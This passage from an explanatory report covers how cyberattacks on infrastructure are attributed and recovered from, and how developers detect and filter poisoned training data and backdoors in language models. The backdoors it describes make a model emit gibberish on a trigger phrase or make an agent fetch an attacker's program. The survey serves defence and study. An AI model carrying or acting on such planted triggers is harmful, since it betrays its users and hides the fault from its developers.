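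Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, paid more attention to infrastructure. According to Andy Greenberg in Wired, he traced the infected documents behind the attack to a domain that had also been used in intrusions into American election systems in 2016. In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, with the Olympic attack and others. Security companies call their unit Sandworm.

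### Poland: Static Tundra or Sandworm?

The disagreement over Poland is about which group carried out the attack. CERT Polska based its attribution mainly on the hacked servers and Cisco routers that the attacker had used. The team used commercial records of internet traffic to find more devices with almost identical characteristics. The devices' communications largely matched Cisco's and the FBI's descriptions of the network used by one cluster, meaning activity that analysts treat as the work of one group. Cisco calls this cluster Static Tundra, and the security company CrowdStrike calls it Berserk Bear. The Hacker News reports that analysts link the cluster to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), and that it is also known as Havex, the name of the espionage program described earlier.

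The security companies ESET and Dragos named Sandworm instead, with moderate confidence. ESET cited several code similarities between DynoWiper, the wiper used in Poland, and ZOV, a wiper it attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. It also noted that Sandworm had attacked energy companies before, including Polish ones, and ESET knew of no other group that had used wipers against targets in the European Union.

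CERT Polska also compared DynoWiper with older Sandworm tools and judged the similarity "too low" to attribute it to Sandworm. The script that spread the wiper used a technique known from Sandworm but shared no code with Sandworm's scripts. A second wiper, used against the manufacturing company, did not help with attribution because a language model had probably written most of it, leaving nothing distinctive. The team could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part at all. It described its own finding as an overlap with Static Tundra's infrastructure and gave no level of confidence.

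Either attribution requires accepting something new. This would be the first destructive attack publicly attributed to Static Tundra, while attributing it to Sandworm would mean that Sandworm used infrastructure matching someone else's. ESET's point about wipers is weak evidence on its own, because every group that uses wipers must at some point use one for the first time.

ESET suggested that another group may have prepared the access before Sandworm did the damage, which would reconcile the findings. Centre 16 and Sandworm belong to different Russian services, which could in principle cooperate. But CERT Polska found the overlap in the connections used to deploy the wiper as well as in the original break-in, so a simple handover doesn't explain everything. The two groups would also have had to share infrastructure during the destructive stage. The dispute matters to defenders who want to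 know which methods to expect, but less to a government deciding whether to blame Russia, because both groups are Russian.

### France: a name in four weeks

France named a culprit on 9 November, four weeks after intruders overheated refrigerators at about 700 sites. Its Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a five-page report. It named Reza Salarvand and Mahdi Lashgarian as the unit's leaders and Hamid Reza Lashgarian as head of the larger cyber centre to which it belongs. The published evidence included:

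- **Servers.** According to Outlook India, the infrastructure used in the attack had also scanned Schneider Electric equipment, the make that intruders attacked at French hydroelectric plants the same night. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026) dates large-scale scanning by the unit to April.
- **An address.** The attackers used an internet address linked to devices in Iran, as Food Processing's *France Blames Iran for Refrigeration Cyberattack* reports from NBC News.
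- **A tool.** They looked for exposed refrigeration equipment with a Chinese-made scanning tool, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*. The French report associates the tool with the unit.
- **Language.** Investigators found traces of Farsi in the attack infrastructure.
- **Publicity.** CyberbanNews, an outlet associated with the unit, publicised the attack on 13 October.

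Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* calls this a *faisceau d'indices*, a body of clues that point the same way. The reused servers are better evidence than the scanning tool or the Farsi text, because other attackers can use the same tool and a forger could quickly plant the text. To frame Iran using the servers, somebody would have needed to control them during the earlier scanning too, or to take them over afterwards. But outsiders have to trust the French authorities' claim that Shahid Kaveh did the scanning.

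CyberbanNews publicised the attack only after it had happened, which shows little by itself. Shahid Kaveh operates under false hacktivist personas that present its work as that of independent activists. They include CyberAv3ngers, Soldiers of Solomon, Mr. Soul and Cyber Isnaad Front. Outlook India notes that in earlier campaigns these personas exaggerated their attacks or claimed ones that never took place. A video that Cyber Isnaad Front released shortly before the French attack is more suggestive. It was about sabotage at an Israeli food plant and contained a taunt in French, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

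The attack also fits the unit's habits. Alex Orleans of the security company Sublime Security told NPR, in a report republished by Montana Public Radio, that the unit practises on Israeli targets before attacking the same systems in the West. The unit had been documented more than a year earlier, when DomainTools' *Iran's Intelligence Group 13* (2025) described a team within Shahid Kaveh and its place in the Revolutionary Guards.

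Iran's Foreign Ministry rejected the "baseless and malicious allegations" on 10 November. It also accused Paris of blaming foreigners for France's own mismanagement and poor infrastructure, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea prepara nuevas sanciones contra Irán por los ciberataques* (2026). Some of the refrigeration equipment was obsolete, which helps explain how the intruders got in but doesn't identify them.

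Reuters reports in The Straits Times that it couldn't establish exactly how France reached its conclusion, and that Microsoft had privately linked the attack to Iran at least two weeks earlier. The intelligence services in the coordination centre may hold evidence that they don't want to publish. American agencies were less sure. Cybernews' *France points the finger at Iran over fridge attacks* cites the New York Times journalist Dustin Volz, who wrote, based on three unnamed sources, that the agencies had "low confidence" that Iran was responsible and blamed no specific group. The French may have had better access to the damaged equipment, but the published evidence doesn't show whether they did. That evidence makes Iran the most likely culprit, but naming the unit responsible depends more on trust in the French services.

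Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed attacks from the November wave across Europe, but researchers doubted the claims, partly because the groups' earlier operations had been much smaller. ANSSI (2026) had already warned that attackers claim responsibility "noisily (but not always truthfully)". Its director, Vincent Strubel, said that similar methods did not confirm that the same attacker was behind the attack on the French blood service. Anybody who had read about the supermarkets could have copied the idea.

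### Jia Tan and the authors of poison

The XZ backdoor left investigators an unusually full record, because every change that "Jia Tan" made to the project carries a name and a time. *XZ Backdoor: Times, Damned Times, and Scams* (2024), by Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger, analyses those times and concludes that the Chinese time zone on most of them was probably false. A few changes were stamped with a time zone used in Eastern Europe, and Tan worked through Chinese holidays but took time off around Christmas. These clues could also have been planted, and even a genuine time zone covers many countries. Nobody has publicly tied the name to a person, a group or a state.

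Someone who poisons training data may leave much less evidence. A developer might collect an anonymous web page, train on it months later and release the model months after that. By the time the model misbehaves, the page may be gone and its host may have deleted the access logs.

The model doesn't record which document caused the behaviour either. In the pump example, the attacker's five false readings of 25 raised the "normal" average from 10 to 15. Nobody could tell this from the 15 alone, since many other sets of numbers have the same average. Training similarly mixes the effects of billions of words into a language model's parameters, so investigators need the original training data and a way to work out which examples caused the behaviour.

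Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues built such a method for classifiers in *Poison Forensics* (2022). It starts from one wrong answer and the full training set:

1. It sorts the training examples into groups according to how they would change the model's parameters.
2. It makes the model forget one group. If the wrong answer persists, that group was not needed to cause it, and the method discards the group as innocent.
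3. It repeats this with the remaining examples until it can discard no more.

The team tested the method on six kinds of poisoning attack against image and malware classifiers. The method found about 97 per cent of the poisoned examples, and more than 98 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

The search is far larger for language models, because a few hundred poisoned documents may be scattered among billions of words. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how much adding a particular passage to the training data would change the probability of a given answer. They did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters, but the computation required limited how much of the training data they could search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) needs less computation and works on models whose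 training data is public. Within seconds, it finds training passages that match parts of an answer word for word. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, and if a model rewords false claims about vaccines, OLMoTrace may find no match. Neither project tested whether its method could find deliberately planted poison.

Even a perfect method of tracing poison would find only the poisoned document. The investigator would still have to find out who bought the expired domain or used the Wikipedia account, and would find the same hacked servers and false names as in any other case. Some kinds of poison give investigators more evidence. The agent backdoor tested by Hu and colleagues makes the victim's machine fetch a program from an address the attacker controls, so the attacker has to keep a server running. If a poisoned model recommends a particular product, the recommendation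 suggests a motive, although a competitor could have planted it to discredit the seller.

### Does identification deter attackers?

A threat of punishment works only on people who expect their victims to identify them. In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), Martin Libicki therefore treated identifying the attacker as a basic problem for deterrence. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan replied to this kind of pessimism in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), arguing that attribution is a matter of degree and depends partly on how much effort a government thinks a case deserves.

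Recent practice supports Rid and Buchanan. In July 2026 the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for spying and identified the unit responsible for French targets. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, reports that in December 2025 Germany and Denmark also accused Russia of attacks. Denmark's accusation included Z-Pentest's attack on a water utility. Such announcements can come long after the events, since the Danish attack took place in 2024 and the French statement describes the targeting of military email accounts since 2017. Governments also seldom publish enough for others to find a mistake, so it is hard to say how often they are right.

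Identifying attackers has so far led to little punishment. UA.News reports that the United States sanctioned Hamid Reza and Mahdi Lashgarian in 2024, two years before the attack for which France now blames them. In March 2026 the EU sanctioned Iranian entities over cyberattacks. After the French announcement, it began preparing more sanctions, which need the agreement of all 27 members, according to Infobae. Report's *France seeks EU sanctions over cyberattack on French supermarket infrastructure* (2026) notes that the French foreign minister hoped for a decision on 14 December. Iran was already under heavy sanctions and at war with the United States, so more sanctions were unlikely to change its behaviour much.

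CBS News' *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says* reports that the Paris prosecutor's office said the attackers acted "to serve a foreign power". The office has requested international arrest warrants. Warrants can make foreign travel risky for the suspects, but Iran is unlikely to hand over its own officers. The American charges of 2020 didn't stop Sandworm, if ESET is right that the group used wipers in Ukraine in 2024 and 2025.

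This suggests that weak punishment is now a bigger obstacle to deterring states than anonymity is. Sanctions and charges may still have some effect, because nobody can count the attacks they prevented. Some states may even want their victims to guess who was responsible. Orleans thinks the refrigerator attacks were meant to reassert Iranian power abroad, which would hardly work if nobody suspected Iran. A hacktivist persona lets a government frighten people while denying involvement.

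The older argument about anonymity applies better to data poisoning, because a poisoner usually has no reason to publicize the attack and may expect that nobody will find the poisoned document, let alone identify its author.

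## How these attacks differ from theft, extortion and denial of service

An extortionist has to tell the victim about the attack to collect a ransom, but someone who poisons training data can stay silent. Most organisations prepare for theft, extortion and denial of service, and their methods of detecting and repairing attacks work better against those three than against a poisoned model or an altered controller.

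### How the ordinary attacks work

Theft and ransomware usually begin the same way. The attacker gets in with a stolen password, a deceptive email or a flaw that the owner hasn't fixed, then looks for valuable files and for accounts that can open them. A thief copies the files to an outside machine, but the owner still has the originals and the systems keep working. The harm comes later, when somebody sells the data or uses it for fraud.

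Ransomware gangs encrypt the victim's files, often after copying them. Typically the malware makes a random key for each file, encrypts the file with it, and locks that key with the gang's public key. Only the matching secret key can unlock it. The gang keeps that key on its own machines, so the victim may not be able to recover the files by studying the malware. A victim with good backups doesn't need the key, but may still pay to stop the gang from publishing what it copied.

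Extortionists broke into the water utility of Arkansas City, a small town in Kansas, in September 2024. HPPR's *Kansas lawmakers hear about efforts to secure utilities* (2026) reports that, according to officials who spoke to state lawmakers, the screens staff used to control the plants turned black and a ransom note appeared on several monitors. The intruders had been inside for three or four days. The town's only IT employee took the plant off the internet, and staff ran it by hand without interrupting the water supply. Even so, the town spent 60,000 dollars on investigators and lawyers and 105,000 dollars on equipment, plus overtime.

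A denial-of-service flood sends more traffic than the victim's server or internet connection can handle, so the attacker doesn't need to break in. Attackers commonly use a botnet, a large group of hijacked devices that send traffic on command.

Attackers can also use amplification. Some internet services send long replies to short requests without verifying the sender's address. The attacker sends them requests with the victim's address forged as the sender's, so the replies go to the victim. If each reply is 50 times as long as the request, 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) of forged requests becomes 50 Gbit/s at the victim. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters floods for its customers, describes one type of server whose replies are tens to hundreds of times longer than the requests.

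Most denial-of-service floods are short, and small by the standards of large networks. Of the 18.2 million that Cloudflare blocked at the network level between July and September, 96 per cent ended within ten minutes and 98 per cent stayed below 1 Gbit/s (Cloudflare, 2026). A flood of 0.1 Gbit/s is enough to overwhelm an ordinary website.

Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* describes what appears to be the largest flood on public record by late 2026, with a peak of 31.4 terabits per second. Cloudflare's reports on the first nine months of 2026 mention nothing larger. The flood lasted 35 seconds and came from a botnet of more than two million Android devices, most of them cheap televisions, according to The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026). If two million took part, each had to send only about 16 megabits per second, which many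 home connections can manage. Cloudflare blocked the flood automatically, and the peak was about 6 per cent of the capacity the company now claims for its network.

A flood can do much more harm to a victim that can't absorb it. One such attack made the French postal company's online services inaccessible on 22 December 2025, in the busiest week of the year for parcels. La Poste Groupe's *Cyberattack on 22 December* (2025) reports that customers had trouble tracking parcels, using online banking and reaching call centres. Online banking returned to normal on the morning of 24 December, and the company declared all services available on 26 December. Its staff delivered 5.5 million parcels in the first three days, and the bank's cards still worked in shops. According to Techzine, the attack lasted unusually long, and the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) claimed responsibility for it. A second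 flood began on 1 January, with several billion connection attempts a second from several million addresses. The company says it lost no data.

### Seven attacks compared

| | Data theft | Ransomware | Flood | Data poisoning | Backdoor in a model | Backdoor in software | Control-system intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Property broken** | Confidentiality | Availability, often confidentiality | Availability | Integrity, sometimes availability | Integrity | Integrity, then whatever the attacker chooses | Integrity, availability or both |
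| **Delay between act and harm** | Days to years | Usually days or weeks after entry | Seconds | Weeks to years, until people use the model | Until the trigger appears | Minutes to months | Minutes to years |
| **What the victim notices** | Often nothing until the data surfaces | A ransom note | A service that stops responding | Perhaps some odd answers | Nothing without the trigger | Often nothing | A dead screen, a broken pump or nothing |
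| **Harm after the attacker leaves** | Continues | Continues until the victim restores the files | Mostly ends | Continues in every copy of the model | Remains possible in every copy | Continues while the program or stolen keys still work | Continues until staff find and reverse the change |
| **Recovery** | New passwords; lost secrets stay lost | Rebuilding and restoring | Filtering | Finding the poison and retraining | Replacing or retraining the model | Removing the program and replacing keys | Checking logic, repairing machines |
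| **Cost to the attacker** | Low to high | Low to moderate | Low | Low for writing; delivery uncertain | Low to high, depending on access | One stolen key to years of work | Hours to years of work |
| **Victims per effort** | One organisation, perhaps many customers | Usually one organisation | Usually one target at a time | Potentially all of a model's users | Potentially everyone who runs the model | Up to thousands of organisations | One plant, or hundreds with the same set-up |
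| **Attribution** | Moderate to hard | Gang often clear, members less so | Hard | Very hard | Hard, unless suspicion falls on the supplier | Moderate to hard | Moderate to hard |

The columns overlap because a software backdoor is one way to commit theft. The SolarWinds intruders used a backdoor to spy, and the LiteLLM attackers used one to steal passwords. A company that installed the bad LiteLLM release therefore had to both delete the package and replace every key the malware might have copied.

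Floods differ most clearly from the other attacks in how long their effects last. An attacker has to keep sending traffic for an hour to keep a website offline for an hour. An intruder who raises the pump's upper set point at the waterworks from four metres to six only has to do it once, because the value stays at six after the intruder logs out. The effects of poisoned training data also last. The fault stays in the model's parameters even if someone takes the original web page down, and each company that copies the model copies the fault too.

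The delay between an attack and its visible effects matters because evidence and backups don't last. The victim of a denial-of-service flood can study the traffic as it arrives, but by the time a poisoned model gives a harmful answer, its developer may have trained two more models on the same data.

Denial-of-service floods cost little because attackers can rent them. Cloudflare reports that in 2026 police in 21 countries went after more than 75,000 customers of these services. A customer has to pay again for each new target, whereas poisoning spreads a single expense over many victims. The false articles in the experiment on vaccine misinformation cost only a few dollars, and if a developer had collected them to train a model, they would have reached everyone who asked it about vaccines. Intruders into control systems often have to study each plant separately, unless many sites share a set-up,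 as the French supermarkets did.

Attribution depends on what evidence each attacker has to leave behind. Ransomware gangs use recognisable names because victims are more likely to pay a gang known for handing over keys. Amplified floods arrive from the addresses of innocent servers, which don't identify the attacker. Poisoned data on a web page may leave almost no trace. If a backdoor is in a model's parameters, the first suspects are the few people who could have edited them.

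### What recovery takes

Suppose the waterworks suffers four attacks in a year: a flood of traffic against its billing website, ransomware in its office, poisoned readings in its pump detector and altered logic in its PLCs.

The flood is the easiest to deal with. The utility sends its web traffic through a filtering company, which discards requests that match the flood and passes on the rest. Staff may have to restart programs that failed under the load, and Cloudflare warns that such after-effects can last hours or days. The flood changed nothing on the server, so staff don't have to check whether the bills are correct, and the repair is complete once customers can load the page again.

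After a ransomware attack, the utility has to work out when the intruder got in. If the ransom note appears on a Friday and the intruder entered on Monday night, every backup made after the break-in may contain the intruder's tools or an account the intruder created. The utility can restore Sunday's backup and lose the week's records, or reinstall its programs and copy over only the data. This is manageable when the intruder stays three or four days, as in Arkansas City. But Volt Typhoon spent nine months moving through an American water utility, and a utility that keeps 30 nightly backups would have none from before such a break-in.

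A standby site can shorten the interruption. In 2026, intruders damaged servers at Rand Water, which supplies more than 16 million people in South Africa. The company moved its office systems to a second site near Pretoria while staff cleaned the first. An employee quoted in ITWeb's *Hackers breach Rand Water’s defences* thought the company would otherwise have been "in big trouble". Rand Water said that treatment and supply continued normally, but it had not confirmed the type of attack.

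Restoring last month's pump detector doesn't help if the poison was already in last month's data. The engineers have to find the false readings and retrain without them. In the earlier example, five false readings of 25 had moved the alarm boundary from 15 to 17.5. If the engineers find four and miss one, the "normal" average becomes 125 ÷ 11, or about 11.4, and the boundary settles near 15.7. This incomplete clean-up reverses most of the shift, and a reading of 17 sets off the alarm again.

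Removing only some of the poisoned documents may not get rid of a backdoor in a language model. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, and 100 were not. A developer who found and removed half of 500 such documents would leave 250, and might spend millions of dollars retraining the model only to get the backdoor back. To get down to 100, the developer would have to remove 400. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't directly test whether the retraining worked.

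Retraining the pump detector takes seconds, but proving that the PLCs are clean takes expertise that only one person at the utility may have. After the lockouts of July 2026, FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) advised utilities to compare the program running on each PLC with a known good version, including reusable blocks of code and the settings for inputs and outputs. It also advised them to check the backup for malicious logic before loading it, and to look for changes in the modems, operator displays and workstations connected to the PLC. If the utility has 30 PLCs and its engineer can examine two a day, the work takes three working weeks.

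Even then, the result depends on the workstation the engineer uses. Stuxnet hid its additions from engineers who read the controller's program through an infected computer. The waterworks can guard against that by using a freshly installed computer and by testing the equipment itself. Engineers can fill the tank and check whether the pump stops at four metres, then whether the float switch cuts the power at four and a half. Such a test is good evidence about the conditions it covers, but it would miss logic that misbehaves only on a certain date, just as testing a backdoored model without the trigger would miss the backdoor.

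The utility also has to choose between restoring its systems quickly and preserving evidence, because a quick restoration can erase the logs that might show what else the attacker did. This happened at the smaller Polish heat and power plant.

### Cases that don't fit neatly

In May 2021, a ransomware gang called DarkSide attacked the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the east coast of the United States. The gang had entered through an old VPN account that required only a password. Nobody has reported that the gang touched a pump or valve. The company stopped the pipeline itself, and its chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told the Senate that it did so to keep the malware from reaching the control systems. Drivers emptied petrol stations across several states. The company paid the gang about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline after five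 days, relying partly on its own backups because the gang's decryption program was slow.

The Colonial Pipeline attack used ordinary ransomware, yet it disrupted more people's lives than most intrusions into control systems have. The size of the public effect is therefore a poor way to classify an attack, because much of it depends on whether the victim can operate without its office network and how sure it is that the intruder hasn't gone further. Colonial shut its pipeline for five days because it wasn't sure that other systems were safe, though no one has shown that they were compromised. Arkansas City's operators lost their control screens but kept the water running.

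In late July 2026, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the town's treatment plant wasn't working, as McLaughlin reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Intruders had attacked more than 30 water systems in the state. According to the FBI and EPA, whose warning covered at least seven states, the intruders connected to PLCs exposed to the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, so that staff could neither see nor control the equipment. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater into the pipes. CISA (2026) adds that the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026) later counted at least 12 affected states and reported that the US government tentatively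 blamed Iran.

The Minnesota lockouts resembled ransomware, but Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide* reports that the state found no demand for money, so the utilities could not pay to regain access. The lockouts also resembled a denial-of-service flood, because the main loss was availability and staff could tell that something was wrong. But a flooded device recovers when the traffic stops, whereas these controllers kept the intruders' passwords. Once a town had regained access to a controller, it could reload a clean copy of its program if it had one; otherwise it might have to reconstruct years of adjustments.

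Running a plant by hand in the meantime is expensive because it takes more staff. The water plant in Concord, New Hampshire, which escaped the attacks, would need more than twice as many staff without automation, according to the New Hampshire Bulletin.

The lockouts also show how one method can reach many victims. Braham's mayor told The Bond Buyer that the intruders hit everyone whose system was exposed in the same way. The FBI and EPA suggest one reason is that outside suppliers had set up several utilities' networks alike. At least one organisation also found that the logic in its PLCs differed from what it should have been at several sites. That victim faced a slow recovery, because a new password would have restored access but not the program. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that altered logic could keep operators from noticing dangerous levels of chemicals. An obvious lockout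 gives staff a reason to look for such changes, but they may also assume it was the whole attack.

Some plants now keep their SCADA server in a cloud company's data centre and reach it through an encrypted connection. *ICS-Sniper* (Mitra, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker on the route between the plant and the server can disrupt the plant without reading any messages. Encryption hides a message's contents but not its size, direction or timing. Controllers exchange messages in regular patterns, which change when the process moves to a new stage, such as when a tank is full and a valve closes. The attacker watches one cycle to learn when these changes occur, then discards messages just before and during a change in a later cycle.

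This can be dangerous because controllers that get no new data keep using the last value they received. In an example from the paper, a pump feeds a second tank and has to stop soon after that tank's inlet valve closes. If the message about the valve never arrives, the pump keeps pushing water against the closed valve, and the pipe may burst.

The measured effects were milder. On a model water plant with simulated controllers, the team discarded messages for 14 minutes. One attack delayed the supply of clean water by 15 minutes, and another wasted purified water for just over nine minutes. With real controllers, a minute of missing messages caused a two-minute delay. The team also tested eight detectors, some of which monitored the network and others the process. The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers discover a new cyber threat to water and energy networks* explains that some raised alerts,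 but that the two kinds never both did so during the attack in any of the five scenarios. The network detectors checked packets as they arrived, so they were bad at noticing when packets stopped arriving.

ICS-Sniper is by definition a denial-of-service attack, since it makes messages unavailable. It discards selected messages instead of flooding the network, and it distorts the controllers' picture of the process, as a false reading does. To be this precise, the attacker must control a router on the path, which is a demanding requirement, and the process must have recognisable stages. Once the attacker stops discarding messages, the controllers receive current values again, as after a flood, but physical damage such as a burst pipe would remain.

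Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when it reads a trigger phrase. Anthropic describes this as a denial-of-service attack, and it does make the service useless to the user. The attacker must first corrupt the training data, but then needs only one short phrase to spoil an answer. If the waterworks' assistant reads web pages, a page containing the phrase would be enough. When a website is flooded with traffic, its owner has to sort millions of hostile requests from genuine ones, whereas the assistant's owner can block the phrase with a simple filter once they know it. Until then, the fault can look like an ordinary defect in the model. Restarting the service does not remove it.

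### Is it just hacking with a different target?

Intruders into infrastructure often get in as other hackers do, by finding an exposed device and trying a weak password, so a sceptic could say that these intrusions deserve no category of their own. Claroty's *New Research Finds Cybercriminals are Increasingly Targeting Global Critical Infrastructure* (2026) summarises more than 200 attacks by over 20 groups in a year. In 82 per cent, the attackers used remote-desktop software to reach equipment exposed to the internet, and many of the attacks needed neither a software flaw nor much knowledge of the device. Claroty sells protection for such equipment and set out to study politically and socially motivated attacks on exposed devices, so its figure doesn't measure how common this route is among all intrusions. Still, its findings are consistent with what investigators found in Poland, Minnesota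 and France.

The sceptic is right about how intruders get in, so a utility can prevent many of these attacks with security measures familiar in any office. The argument is weaker about what happens after entry. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who forced open certain valves in the refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide ran into the compressors and destroyed them. The command was easy to send, but choosing the right valves took knowledge of refrigeration engineering. Without it, the intruder might have managed only to lock out the staff.

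Other attackers have failed at the same point. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, was supposed to raise chlorine levels. Its author had finished the code that spreads it between computers, but the code for raising chlorine levels only added text to a file. An error also made the program delete itself before that code could run.

ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research on the Iranian-linked group by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. CyberAv3ngers needed no unknown software flaw, because its targets' controllers were open to the internet. Yet it spent 18 months, much longer than access alone required, assembling engineering software for several manufacturers' equipment. With this software, it could rewrite control logic and falsify what operators saw.

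The need for special knowledge may not distinguish these attacks for long, since intruders can reuse a change that works at one supermarket or waterworks at another. The difficulty of recovery is a more lasting difference. Companies can back up their files for almost nothing, but few keep spare compressors. Engineers at the Israeli plant took most of a week to rebuild the refrigeration system because the replacement compressors didn't match the originals.

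The sceptic's argument also doesn't apply to data poisoning. An attacker can publish a false web page, or buy an expired domain that a dataset still lists, without breaking into anything. A developer with perfect passwords and no exposed devices would still collect the page.

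## Defences for machine-learning systems

Developers can't stop strangers from publishing false web pages, but they can choose which pages to train on, limit how much any one page can change the model, and restrict what the finished model may do.

### Checking where data came from

The water utility fine-tunes its assistant on a few hundred pump manuals, so its engineers can keep a provenance record of where they got each one, when, and who has edited it since. If they learn that somebody broke into a supplier's website in March, they can find every manual they downloaded from it after that and retrain the assistant without them. The record doesn't show whether a manual is accurate. It is also much less useful for pretraining, where most of the billions of pages come from people the developer can't identify.

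A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file and that changes if anybody alters the file. A publisher whose dataset is a list of web addresses can store a hash beside each address, so that anyone who downloads the file later can check whether it has changed. This would defeat the 60-dollar purchase of expired domains described earlier, because the new owner's pictures would not match the stored hashes. Carlini and colleagues, who calculated that price, recommended hashes but noted that websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which also changes the hashes, so the downloader has to throw away harmless data.

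Hashes don't protect against poisoned data that was already present when the publisher calculated them. A malicious Wikipedia edit made just before a snapshot gets a valid hash. To counter this attack, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in an unpredictable order, or holding back recent edits until volunteers have had time to undo the bad ones.

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and the FBI, with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, published the guidance *AI Data Security*. It advises developers to keep provenance records and hashes, sign approved revisions of a dataset, restrict who can change it and look for anomalies before training. Most of these measures protect data that a developer already holds. They would stop an intruder from adding attack readings to a plant's stored records, but would do less about a web page that was false when the developer collected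 it.

### Filtering out the poison

Developers already filter web text to remove spam and duplicates, and they can look for poison at the same time. But an attacker may need to get only a few hundred documents through, such as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. To get 250 through on average, an attacker would have to submit 2,500 if the filter caught 90 per cent of poisoned documents, or 25,000 if it caught 99 per cent. Writing 25,000 would cost about 63 dollars at the price Alber and colleagues paid for false medical articles, although publishing them unnoticed would be much harder.

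The filter also rejects some clean text. If it rejected 1 per cent of the clean documents in a collection of a billion, it would discard about ten million of them to catch a few thousand poisoned ones.

Hu and colleagues planted a command in an agent through pretraining data. They conclude that a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document. Their most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing, and their most effective trigger was a company's name in a file path, so a filter could not detect them by looking for strange strings or imitation conversations.

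Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a closer inspection. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, look for words that have too much influence on a label. They first train a temporary model on part of the suspect data. For every example with the label that the attacker is thought to want, they remove one word at a time and measure the change:

> influence of a word = score for the label with the word − score for the label without it

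One defence averages each word's influence over all the training examples that contain it, deletes the examples with the most influential words, and trains the final model on the rest. This adds between 19 and 32 per cent to the training time. The defender has to specify the attacker's label, so one who doesn't know it would need to repeat the analysis for each label.

The team tested this on small models, mostly text classifiers, with 5 to 10 per cent of the training data poisoned. On one set of film reviews, the MobileBERT classifier gave the attacker's answer to every input containing a rare trigger word. After filtering, it did so for 7.6 per cent of them, and its accuracy on clean reviews fell by less than one percentage point. The method also works against some natural-looking triggers. When the trigger was the name of a fictional social media platform in texts about mental health,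 the attack success rate fell from 100 to 24.7 per cent.

The filter worked badly when the trigger was a biblical writing style. On the same film reviews, the attack success rate fell only from 99.5 to 66.7 per cent, presumably because no single word carries a style. Afane and colleagues don't report what share of the poisoned examples the filter caught or how many clean ones it deleted, so their results can't be compared directly with a scanner's detection and false-alarm rates. They leave testing against attackers who adapt to the filter for future work.

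### Rewriting the data

A developer who can't tell which training examples are poisoned can rewrite all of them. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) uses a language model to reword every example before fine-tuning. For each one, a program first finds similar examples in a collection of harmless text and gives them to the model as a guide. Rewording may remove the trigger, the harmful answer or both.

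The tests covered five published kinds of backdoor on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average attack success rate across all of them, and the total time spent on rewriting, training and answering when one backdoor was tested on the largest model.

| Defence | When it acts | Attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting, guided by harmless examples | Before training | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
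| Rewriting without examples | Before training | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW (trains the model's layers to behave consistently) | During training | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen (replaces suspicious words as the model writes) | During use | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Guided rewriting did best on average and didn't lower the models' average scores on seven standard tests. Halloran and Bhatt report a 58.8 per cent improvement over no defence, but that figure is relative, and nearly a third of the triggered requests still produced the harmful response. They also prove that harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much.

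The method also helped against poison without a trigger. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2.1 per cent of harmful requests before the attack, and with 72.0 per cent after the team fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, of which 2 per cent were malicious. Rewriting the examples before fine-tuning reduced this to 33.4 per cent, which is still far above the original rate.

The five backdoors were all older than this defence, so nobody had designed them to survive rewriting. A rewriting model that screens for harmful content would also probably keep the recommendation of an invented chemistry textbook that Chaudhari and colleagues hid in correct solutions, because it looks harmless. Rewriting a fine-tuning set took about a minute in this test, but rewriting a pretraining set would mean generating trillions of tokens.

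### Training that tolerates some poison

In the pump example, five false "normal" readings, each with a value of 25, raised the average from 10 to 15 and moved the alarm boundary from 15 to 17.5. A simple remedy from robust statistics is to use the median, the middle reading when they are sorted, instead of the average.

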